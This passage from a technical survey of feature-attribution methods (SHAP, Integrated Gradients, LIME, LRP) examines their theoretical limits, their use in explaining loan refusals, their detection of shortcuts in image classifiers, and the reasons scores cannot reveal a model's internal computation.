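The correction also discards information. Fixing another feature can't undo a guarantee, so the scores are never negative and don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. If the output is a number, someone has to decide how much it may change before it counts as different. A single combination of values can break a guarantee, even if no real applicant would have it.

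Proving that a set of features is sufficient to guarantee a prediction is usually impractical for a large network. The nuSHAP software instead checks a sample of inputs and treats the set as sufficient if none of them contradicts this, so its scores depend on the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP and nuSHAP rankings on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap among the top five features from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on an iris dataset, which has only four features, to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the major findings of papers that rely on SHAP need reassessment. That seems right where researchers treated a low score as proof that a feature had no effect. Where researchers used SHAP to explain why an output differed from the average, disagreement with nuSHAP is not evidence of a mistake, because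 nuSHAP measures something else.

### The impossibility theorem

Létoffé and colleagues built their models to produce misleading scores, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem affects a wide class of models and methods. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (the scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output) and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but don't prove it.

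Reading an explanation can be treated as a statistical test. The reader sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of choosing "falls". Its specificity is the probability of correctly choosing "rises" for the rising model on which the test does worst. Its sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing "falls" for the falling model on which it does worst.

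Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each. Someone who always answers "falls" has 0 and 1. Guessing can achieve any pair of values that adds up to 1, and the theorem is that no test based on the scores can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes at least one value of the feature outside the range in question. If the question concerns changes in income of up to $5,000, one baseline applicant whose income is further away than that is enough. The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

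A model with one feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and we want to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1.

1. Build a model that falls in this range, with the output 2 − *x*. Its output is 1.1 at *x* = 0.9 and 1 at the input.
2. Continue it to the left of 0.9 with a straight line. If the line reaches 0 at *x* = 0, the feature's score is 1 − 0 = 1. If it reaches −4, the score is 5, and if it reaches 4, the score is −3. Tilting the line can therefore produce any score without changing the model between 0.9 and 1.1.
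3. Build a rising model, with the output *x* in this range, and continue its line to 0 at *x* = 0. Its score is also 1.
4. Apply any test to the two models. It receives the same score for both, so it must choose "falls" with the same probability *p* for both. It is right about the falling model with probability *p* and about the rising model with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, and the worst cases can't be better.

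If the baseline is a distribution instead of one point, tilting the line changes the average output and therefore the score. If the model has more features, the constructed models can ignore the others. The same construction works for any pair of behaviours, such as a feature that matters near the input and one that doesn't. It also works however narrow the range is, because the scores still depend on outputs far from the input.

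### Worst cases and ordinary cases

This result is about the worst case, so a test that was right about every network except one strange pair would still count as no better than guessing. Any short summary of a large network will also be the same for some networks that differ. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their matching networks differ in exactly the behaviour the reader wants to know about. That doesn't show how often trained networks resemble the constructed ones.

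For models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the score provably has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain baselines. For example, let *n* = 2, the input be 1, and the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope at the input is 2*a* − 1, so their signs differ whenever *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. With *a* = 1, the output rises with *x* at the input, but the score is −0.64.

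This calculation is less damaging than the theorem in one respect, because someone who knew that the model had the form *ax*² − *x* could work out *a* from the score, and then the slope. The score's sign is still a poor guide to the slope, and users of real networks rarely know anything so specific about the model's form.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained and tested ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three were collections of images. Using 20 test examples, the researchers moved the value of each feature they examined up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the scores could predict if raising the feature gave higher outputs than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

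SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because they measure the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The tabular results are stronger evidence than the image results. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the SHAP scores were approximated by covering groups of pixels. A method could fail to predict the effect of one pixel and still be good at finding an important region. The tabular tasks didn't have this problem, and they tested the effect of raising or lowering one number, which is what borrowers and auditors ask about.

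For linear models, however, all of these methods recover the model's behaviour, provided the reader accounts for the baseline. The gradient, wherever it exists, also gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes, because it measures the model's response to them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not guarantee this, however small the change.

### Changing the input and running the model again

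A person with access to the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from a score. To find out how the prediction would change if an applicant earned $5,000 more, they can enter the higher income and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature.

Their guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, because a large change then can't be confined to a single value, and random tries will eventually find it. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the aim is to detect whether the output changes by at least 0.01 as the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, each random try has a 40% chance of detecting a model that is sensitive in this way, so five tries will detect it 92% of the time. The method never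 flags a model that doesn't respond.

The number of model runs needed grows quickly when features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to detect sensitivity to ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, more than 90% of the time. The calculation assumes only the limit on how fast the model's output changes, so a method that uses more of the model's structure could need far fewer runs.

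### Advice for a refused applicant

A lender often has to explain a refusal to someone who can't run the model. In the United States, credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons, usually no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares giving these reasons with giving counterfactual explanations, which describe a change, such as earning $5,000 more, that would have led to a different decision.

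The official guidance that Barocas and colleagues cite suggests two ways to find the main reasons for rejecting an applicant. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who only just passed. Either way, the applicant learns which factors put them furthest below the average, but not what would get them approved. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

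Suppose a lender adds up points and approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant has 48 points, having received 10 fewer than average for income and 3 fewer for length of employment. If the features are independent, their Shapley scores are −10 and −3, and income is the main reason for the denial under the official method as well. But if six more months in the same job would add 2 points, the applicant could qualify just by waiting, even though length of employment is the smaller reason for the denial.

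Knowing the reason for a decision doesn't always tell the applicant whether to raise or lower the feature it names. The guidance lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their jobs for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five or more. Advice to raise or lower a feature is reliable only if the model is monotonic in it, meaning that moving the feature in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse.

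One action can also change several features. Someone who changes jobs to earn more goes back to zero on length of employment, so the higher income may not be enough to change the prediction. Someone who waits for a raise improves both features and may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. Neither a Shapley score nor a simple counterfactual explanation accounts for this, because both treat each feature as if a person could change it separately.

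Average-based reasons can instead help someone contest a refusal, because they need to know what counted against them, even if they can't change it. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation built from changes that are easy to make could hide that a decision depended largely on something like race.

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that attribution methods can't always meet two reasonable demands at once. The first is that if a change of limited size would get the person the outcome they want, the scores point in a direction that would achieve it. Any such direction will do, and the scores can be anything if no such change exists. The second is robustness, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a sudden jump in the scores. For each of a broad range of goals, there is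 a model for which no attribution method can satisfy both demands.

One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The model computes *d*², where *d* is the difference in average brightness between the person and the background. Suppose that the website requires *d*² to be at least 1 and that the user can change *d* by at most 1.2. A user with *d* = 0.5 can succeed only by increasing *d*, so the score must be positive. A user with *d* = −0.5 can succeed only by decreasing it, so the score must be negative. If the score changes smoothly between these two pictures, it must be zero somewhere between them. At that point the score doesn't show the user which way to change *d*, even though the user could still produce an acceptable picture.

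Every attribution method therefore fails one of the two demands for some models. SmoothGrad's scores never jump, so for some models, changing the input as they indicate must be useless. Counterfactual explanations always identify a change that works if one is within reach, so they must sometimes jump. Fokkema and colleagues note that both demands can be met for linear models, where changing the input in the same direction helps everyone.

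For advice, robustness seems the better property to give up. Two users with *d* = 0.01 and *d* = −0.01 might get opposite instructions, but both would end up with acceptable pictures. The difference could still look arbitrary, and a lender would struggle to defend it if two nearly identical applicants compared letters. Fokkema and colleagues suggest avoiding this by offering several attributions. Both users could then learn that they can make the background either lighter or darker.

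### Conclusions that Shapley values do support

Shapley values with a single baseline are best justified when they explain the difference between two particular inputs. For example, a bank might want to know why a customer's risk score is higher this month than last month. With last month's data as the baseline, the Shapley values divide the whole increase among the features that changed.

If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is also exactly how much the output would fall if that feature alone returned to its baseline value (a negative score means the output would rise). For both *f* = *x* and *g* = 3*x* − 2*x*², the score is 1, and returning *x* from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 1. A feature in such a model contributes the same amount to every coalition. This avoids Kumar and colleagues' objection that a Shapley value generally doesn't match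 the effect of any specific action because it averages over many coalitions.

Even there, a zero score shows only that returning *x* to its baseline value would not change the output. At *x* = 1.5, the output of *g* is 0, as it is at the baseline, so *x* gets a score of zero even though the output is falling steeply, with a slope of −3.

A score supports stronger conclusions when the model is monotonic, even if its features interact. Suppose a lender's model is built so that more income never lowers the output, and an applicant's income is above the baseline. Income's marginal contribution can't be negative in any coalition, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. A score of zero therefore means that switching income from its baseline to its actual value changes nothing, for any combination of the other features' baseline and actual values. A positive score means that the switch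 raises the output for at least one such combination. Raising income further can't lower the output, but it might not raise it either, because the output may already have levelled off.

Interventional Shapley values are zero for any feature the model ignores, so if an exact calculation gives an applicant's sex a nonzero score, the model must respond to sex for at least some combination of the other features. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores sex, so an auditor still has to change the recorded sex and run the model again, preferably for many different applicants.

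## Finding biases and shortcuts

Changing an input and rerunning the model only tests features that someone thought to change. The main argument for highlights and attributions is that they can point to a feature nobody suspected, such as a mark in the corner of a photograph, which a person can then test.

"Bias" here means unwanted dependence, where the output changes with a feature that the model should ignore. People also use the word for unequal outcomes between groups, which is a different problem. A lender's model that uses only income might approve 60% of men and 45% of women because their incomes differ, without responding to sex. Unwanted dependence can also occur without unequal outcomes. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) describes a lender who judges men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history. Such a lender could approve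 both groups at the same rate while applying different standards to them. An auditor can find unequal outcomes by counting approvals, but has to examine how the model responds to its inputs to find unwanted dependence.

Many of a model's unwanted dependences are shortcuts it learned from its training data. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on cues from the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Hiding the face was the decisive test. The best-known cases in machine learning also needed a test in addition to the explanation.

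### Snow behind the wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers had therefore confirmed the shortcut before they showed anyone an explanation.

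They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights, which marked the snow, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

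The highlights probably helped, but the experiment can't show by how much. Both errors suggested that the model was relying on snow, and 12 students had noticed this without any highlights. No comparison group answered the questions twice without highlights, so some of the change may have come from a second look.

Another experiment in the same paper examined a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94.0% right on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. It had relied on features such as message headers and authors' names. After the researchers removed many of these features, a new version got 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the worse classifier, but people recruited online were good at picking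 the better one from explanations.

Other recruits, who weren't machine-learning experts, looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words for deletion. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, and after three rounds it did much better on the web pages. The three rounds took each sequence of recruits about 11 minutes in total. The recruits knew they were looking for words to remove but not which ones. Words may suit this kind of search because a reader can often tell that a word has nothing to do with the topic.

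### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a deep network with an older kind of image classifier. Both recognised horses very accurately. The researchers explained the two models' predictions using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it at each step until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score.

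The deep network's heat map fell on the horse and rider. The older classifier's heat map fell mostly on the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. People had not noticed the tags because the collection had 9,963 images, and people rarely look through so many.

The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The heat map had only suggested that the tag affected the older classifier's output, and these edits showed that it did.

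The deep network had a shortcut of its own, which people missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with software that grouped similar heat maps. Some pictures of aeroplanes got their scores from strips that the researchers had added at the edges to make the images square. These strips were mostly plain blue in the aeroplane pictures, and filling them in differently strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence than the snow experiment that heat maps can reveal unknown shortcuts, though the discovery depended on comparing many of them at once.

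### Marks on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

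The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. Other marked areas included arrows, the image edges and the shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. Letters more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the others lowered them. Swapping the letters had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks were using the patient's position.

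The comparison with random patches matters because almost any edit changes a network's output a little. The drop on Spanish images also supports the finding, but a model can rely on shortcuts without such a drop. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data, so a network could use that shortcut there and still score well.

### Heat maps that mark any watermark

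*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to test whether a heat map that falls on a tag, as in these cases, shows that the model learned to use the tag. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help. A third version had no watermarks.

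Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on all three.

The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. All five attribution methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and two kinds of LRP, typically gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when a watermark was present, whichever data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue or a meaningless mark in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector gave similar results.

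Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow what stands out in an image. Their result doesn't overturn the finding about the horse classifier, because cutting and pasting the tag had changed its answers. The two models had also produced different heat maps, with the deep network's falling on the horse and rider. But a heat map over a tag is weak evidence of a shortcut until someone changes the tag and checks whether the model's answers change.

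The experiment is also limited because watermarks affected even networks trained without them, which fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when tested on the version where watermarks went mostly with dogs. An attribution could therefore correctly mark the watermark as influencing the output of a network that had never learned it as a clue.

### Shortcuts that people were not told about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied people who don't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. A model counted as relying on the added signal if putting that signal on images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of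 them to that class. In a sound model, the signal moved fewer than 10%.

They compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For bone age, maps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from models that didn't rely on the tag scored between 0.41 and 0.63 on the same tagged images across the two X-ray tasks, so they often marked the tag as well. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

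An engineer who doesn't know about a tag may also look only at images without one. On such images, most methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of model, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. The maps differed, but they couldn't mark a tag that wasn't there, and an engineer usually has no sound model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

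Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants learned that there might be a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, shortcut model | Warned, sound model | Warned, shortcut model |
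|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw SmoothGrad gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the shortcut model a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned. The lower rating is a sign of caution, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they weren't rejecting the shortcut model. Only the warned participants who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as stripes, but someone has to choose the concept first.

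Adebayo and colleagues' results look much worse than the snow experiment's, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked how the classifier told the animals apart, which encourages people to look for a cue, while Adebayo and colleagues asked for a recommendation and a reason.

The evidence for text is less uniform. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of text classifiers that planted shortcuts in a similar way. It found that the performance of attribution methods varied with the task, the shortcut and the dataset, so a method that finds one planted word may miss another kind of cue.

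### Shortcuts with no location

Unlike a tag in the corner of an image, blur, brightness and style can affect the whole image. A heat map that marks a blurred background doesn't show whether the blur or the objects in the background affected the prediction. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, none of the attribution methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

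Clark and colleagues described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, so that brightness had its own importance score. They darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, which made both darkness and brightness clues to the label. A network trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness was no longer a clue. Four of the five methods gave lightness a larger share of the importance in bright images and a smaller share in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. Only Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright images specifically when brightness had been a clue in training.

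It can be more effective to look for such shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect a single property, such as sharpness. If one of these models can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it, that property is an available shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It shows which shortcuts a model could exploit, so someone still has to check whether a particular model does.

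A model can also use the absence of something as a shortcut. In the cat and dog experiment, a missing watermark was as good a clue to "cat" as a watermark was to "dog". But on images without a watermark, the empty area got only about average importance. Similarly, in Xie and Al-Moubayed's test on GPT-2, SHAP did much worse with deleted opinions than with inserted ones. A reader who looks only at what an attribution marks could therefore miss that a model relies on a blank field in a loan application.

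### Suppressor variables

A suppressor is a feature that has no relation to the target but helps the model correct another feature. Attributions often give it weight, so it can look like a bias.

Suppose men and women are equally creditworthy on average, but a lender's records understate every woman's creditworthiness by 10 points. The best model adds those points back:

estimate = recorded score + 10 if the applicant is a woman

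A woman with a recorded score of 50 and a man with a recorded score of 60 both get 60, which is correct. If half of the applicants are women, the interventional Shapley score for sex is +5 for every woman and −5 for every man. Sex doesn't predict creditworthiness, but the model needs it to correct the records.

The attribution correctly shows that the output depends on sex. If an auditor took this as proof of an unfair advantage and removed sex from the model, women would get estimates 10 points below those of equally creditworthy men. Whether the lender may use sex in this way is a legal and ethical question. Clark and colleagues, whose example is predicting a person's risk of reoffending, argue that it may generally be desirable to use race or sex only to remove its influence from a prediction.

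Checking whether a feature is related to the target on its own can help identify a suppressor. In this example, average creditworthiness is the same for men and women, yet the model uses sex, so it must be using sex to interpret something else. But the check requires a trustworthy measure of the target, and the lender's own records would wrongly show that women are less creditworthy.

Deletion tests don't solve the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, and so an attribution method scores better on these tests if it marks the suppressor as important. Such an attribution can be faithful to the model and still mislead someone who assumes that every important feature is itself associated with the target.

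### Proxies

A model can depend on a protected attribute that isn't among its inputs. If a lender leaves out ethnic origin but includes postcode, ethnic origin can't have an interventional score, and postcode gets the credit. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warn that proxies such as postcode and occupation can hide the source of discrimination. The score shows that postcode mattered, but an auditor needs population data to find out how closely postcode is related to ethnic origin.

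The effect can also be spread over many features. If ten features each lower one group's average output by 1 point, the total gap is 10 points, but no single feature stands out. An auditor can find this by averaging each feature's Shapley score separately for the two groups, with the same baseline for everyone. The differences between the averages add up to the gap in average output. In another 10-point gap, for example, income might account for 6 points, length of employment for 3 and postcode for 1. This breakdown shows which inputs produced the gap, but not whether income is a fair reason for it.

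Proxies are harder to recognize in images. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays, even those from other hospitals. A model for diagnosing a disease that is more common in one sex could therefore use the patient's sex even if nobody entered it. A heat map might mark part of the chest, but it wouldn't show whether the model used that region to detect the disease or the patient's sex.

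### Reading fairness from attributions

Popoola and Sheppard (2025) use attributions to check whether a model applies the same standards to different groups. They pair each applicant with a real person of the other sex or race who had the same actual outcome and the most similar finances. They calculate Integrated Gradients for both people from the same baseline, treat each person's scores as a vector scaled to length 1, and take half the distance between the two vectors. A result of 0 means the two sets of scores have identical proportions, and 1 means they are exactly opposed.

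A shared baseline matters when comparing groups because separate baselines can themselves create a difference in the credit a feature gets. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 and another earns $62,000, while the averages for their groups are $50,000 and $55,000. The first applicant is $10,000 above their group's average and the second is $7,000 above theirs, so with separate baselines the second gets less credit for a higher income. If the first group's average is the baseline for both, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above it.

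On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, Popoola and Sheppard tested three methods designed to equalise error rates between men and women. For about 90% of people, the resulting models gave both members of the pair the same prediction, but for what the researchers counted as different reasons. A model trained to keep the attributions similar reduced this share to 17%. The average distance between the pair's attributions was 0.21 for this model, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the others. Because the model was trained to minimise that distance, its lower score is not independent evidence of fairness.

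The measure can also indicate different reasoning when a model treats everyone alike. Suppose a model adds income and length of employment, both measured in standard deviations from the baseline. One applicant is 0.1 above the baseline in income and at the baseline in employment, and the other is the reverse. Their finances are very similar, and both get an output of 0.1. But their scaled attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a distance of 0.71, which is higher than any model's average in the paper. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between paired people can raise the score and say that close matching limits this. However, for people near the baseline, the scaling can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

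An attribution that shows no sign of bias doesn't prove that a model is fair either, because some explainers can be made to hide the model's dependence on a protected attribute. In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard claim that no explanation based only on a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its process is fair, though they only sketch a proof.

Changing the recorded sex on an applicant's data and rerunning the model avoids comparing two different people. Popoola and Sheppard object that this can create combinations of attributes that rarely occur in real life, and it doesn't change proxies such as occupation. But if changing only the recorded sex changes the prediction, the model has treated two otherwise identical applications differently.

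## Why attributions do not show how the inputs were used

An auditor who changes the recorded sex on an application and sees the score move has learned that the model responds to sex, but not what steps led to the new score. Even running the model on every possible application wouldn't reveal the steps, and most attributions have the same limit. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps.
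2. Many attribution methods depend only on the function, so they give both programs the same scores.
3. Scores that are the same for both programs can't tell anyone which steps a program took.

### Two programs that add

Suppose two programs add two-digit numbers. The first looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs from 00 + 00 to 99 + 99. The second uses the method children learn at school. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. Both programs output 85.

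If the features are the four digits and the baseline is 00 + 00, the Shapley values are 40 for the 4, 7 for the 7, 30 for the 3 and 8 for the 8. They are the same for both programs, and nothing in them corresponds to the table or to the carried 1.

The difference matters when part of a program breaks. If someone deletes the table's entry for 47 + 38, the first program fails only on that sum. If someone breaks the step that carries a 1 to the tens column, the second program fails on 45% of all sums, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add to ten or more.

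Sundararajan and colleagues made the second premise a requirement when they designed Integrated Gradients. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, two networks that give the same output for every input must get identical attributions. They reason that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't involve how the network works inside. They also don't want the scores to depend on which of two sets of internal numbers training might arrive at, when both compute the same function.

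Plain gradients are also implementation invariant, and so is LIME, apart from its random sampling. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that Shapley values have this property too, with either the conditional or the interventional value function.

These methods therefore leave out the steps by design. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that without the axiom, attributions might carry information about a network's architecture. Telling the two adding programs apart would require that kind of information. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they haven't addressed the logic a network uses.

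Two trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so their scores will usually differ. These scores differ because the networks' outputs differ, possibly for inputs that never occur in practice, so they don't show whether the networks' steps differ. Two networks could go through the same kinds of steps with slightly different numbers and get different scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that models with the same outputs must reason in the same way. The adding programs contradict this assumption. A method that correctly showed that one program uses a table and the other carries digits would fail such a test.

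### Methods that look inside the model

The second premise doesn't hold for every method. Attention weights, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation all use a model's internal states. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) lists DeepLIFT, deconvolution and Guided Backprop as methods whose scores can differ between equivalent networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe two small networks that take two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. When neither feature is negative, both networks output the larger of zero and *x*₁ − 1 − *x*₂. The first network does all the subtraction and then replaces a negative result with zero. The second subtracts 1 from *x*₁ and replaces a negative result with zero, then subtracts *x*₂ and again replaces a negative result with zero. At (3, 1), both output 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 1.5 and *x*₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks.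 DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline and passes the differences back through the network, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the version that estimates conditional averages, can also give equivalent models different scores. When a feature is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights each branch by the share of training examples that took it. For example, suppose the model is 10*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ + 30*x*₁*x*₂, and 40% of the training examples are (0, 0), 40% are (1, 1), 10% are (1, 0), and 10% are (0, 1). Two decision trees can compute this model exactly, one checking *x*₁ first and the other checking *x*₂ first.

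If only *x*₁ = 1 is known, the algorithm goes down the *x*₁ = 1 branch of the first tree, where 80% of the examples have *x*₂ = 1, so the expected output is 50. In the second tree it meets the split on *x*₂ first, where the examples divide evenly, so the expected output is 35. The same calculation for *x*₂ = 1 gives 40 and 52. The average output is 27, which leads to these scores at (1, 1):

| Tree | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ |
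|---|---|---|
| Checks *x*₁ first | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| Checks *x*₂ first | 8 | 25 |

The interventional scores are 14 and 19 for both trees. Filom and colleagues found a similar reversal for a substantial share of the data in their own pair of trees. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the same feature gets a positive score in one tree and a negative score in an equivalent one.

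The path-dependent scores contain some information about the steps, since they depend on the order of the splits. But a reader who sees 21.5 and 11.5 can't work out that order, because a different function could produce the same two numbers. A traced computation reports the internal states that these scores only use in their calculation.

### Different functions with the same scores

Attributions also omit information about the function itself. With the baseline (0, 0), the model 25*x*₁ + 35*x*₂ gets scores of 25 and 35 at (1, 1), the same as the 10-20-30 model. But the two models respond differently when a feature is set to zero:

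| Model | Both features | Without *x*₂ | Without *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25*x*₁ + 35*x*₂ | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| 10*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ + 30*x*₁*x*₂ | 60 | 10 | 20 |

Unlike the two adding programs, these models can be told apart from outside by running them without *x*₂. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that using heat maps as explanations assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption is true of the first model and false of the second, but the scores alone don't show whether it holds.

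Choosing other scores for the second model wouldn't help. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a set of scores is from the effect of inserting each possible group of features, and adds up the errors. Scores of 25 and 35 are wrong by 15 for each feature alone and exact for both together, for a total error of 30. The errors for scores of 10 and 20 also total 30, because these scores are exact for each feature alone but wrong by 30 for both together. No pair of scores has a smaller total error. The paper also calculates that, for a sum of two products that share some of their features, the smallest possible error grows exponentially with the number of features.

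### Interactions, groups and pairs of text spans

Interaction indices give scores to pairs of features as well as to single features. The Shapley-Taylor index distinguishes the two models by giving the pair 0 in the first and 30 in the second. Integrated Hessians, the method in *Explaining Explanations* (2020), applies Integrated Gradients twice, first to the output and then to each feature's score. For the second model it gives 17.5 to *x*₁, 27.5 to *x*₂ and 15 to the pair, so it also detects the interaction but assigns half of it to the individual features.

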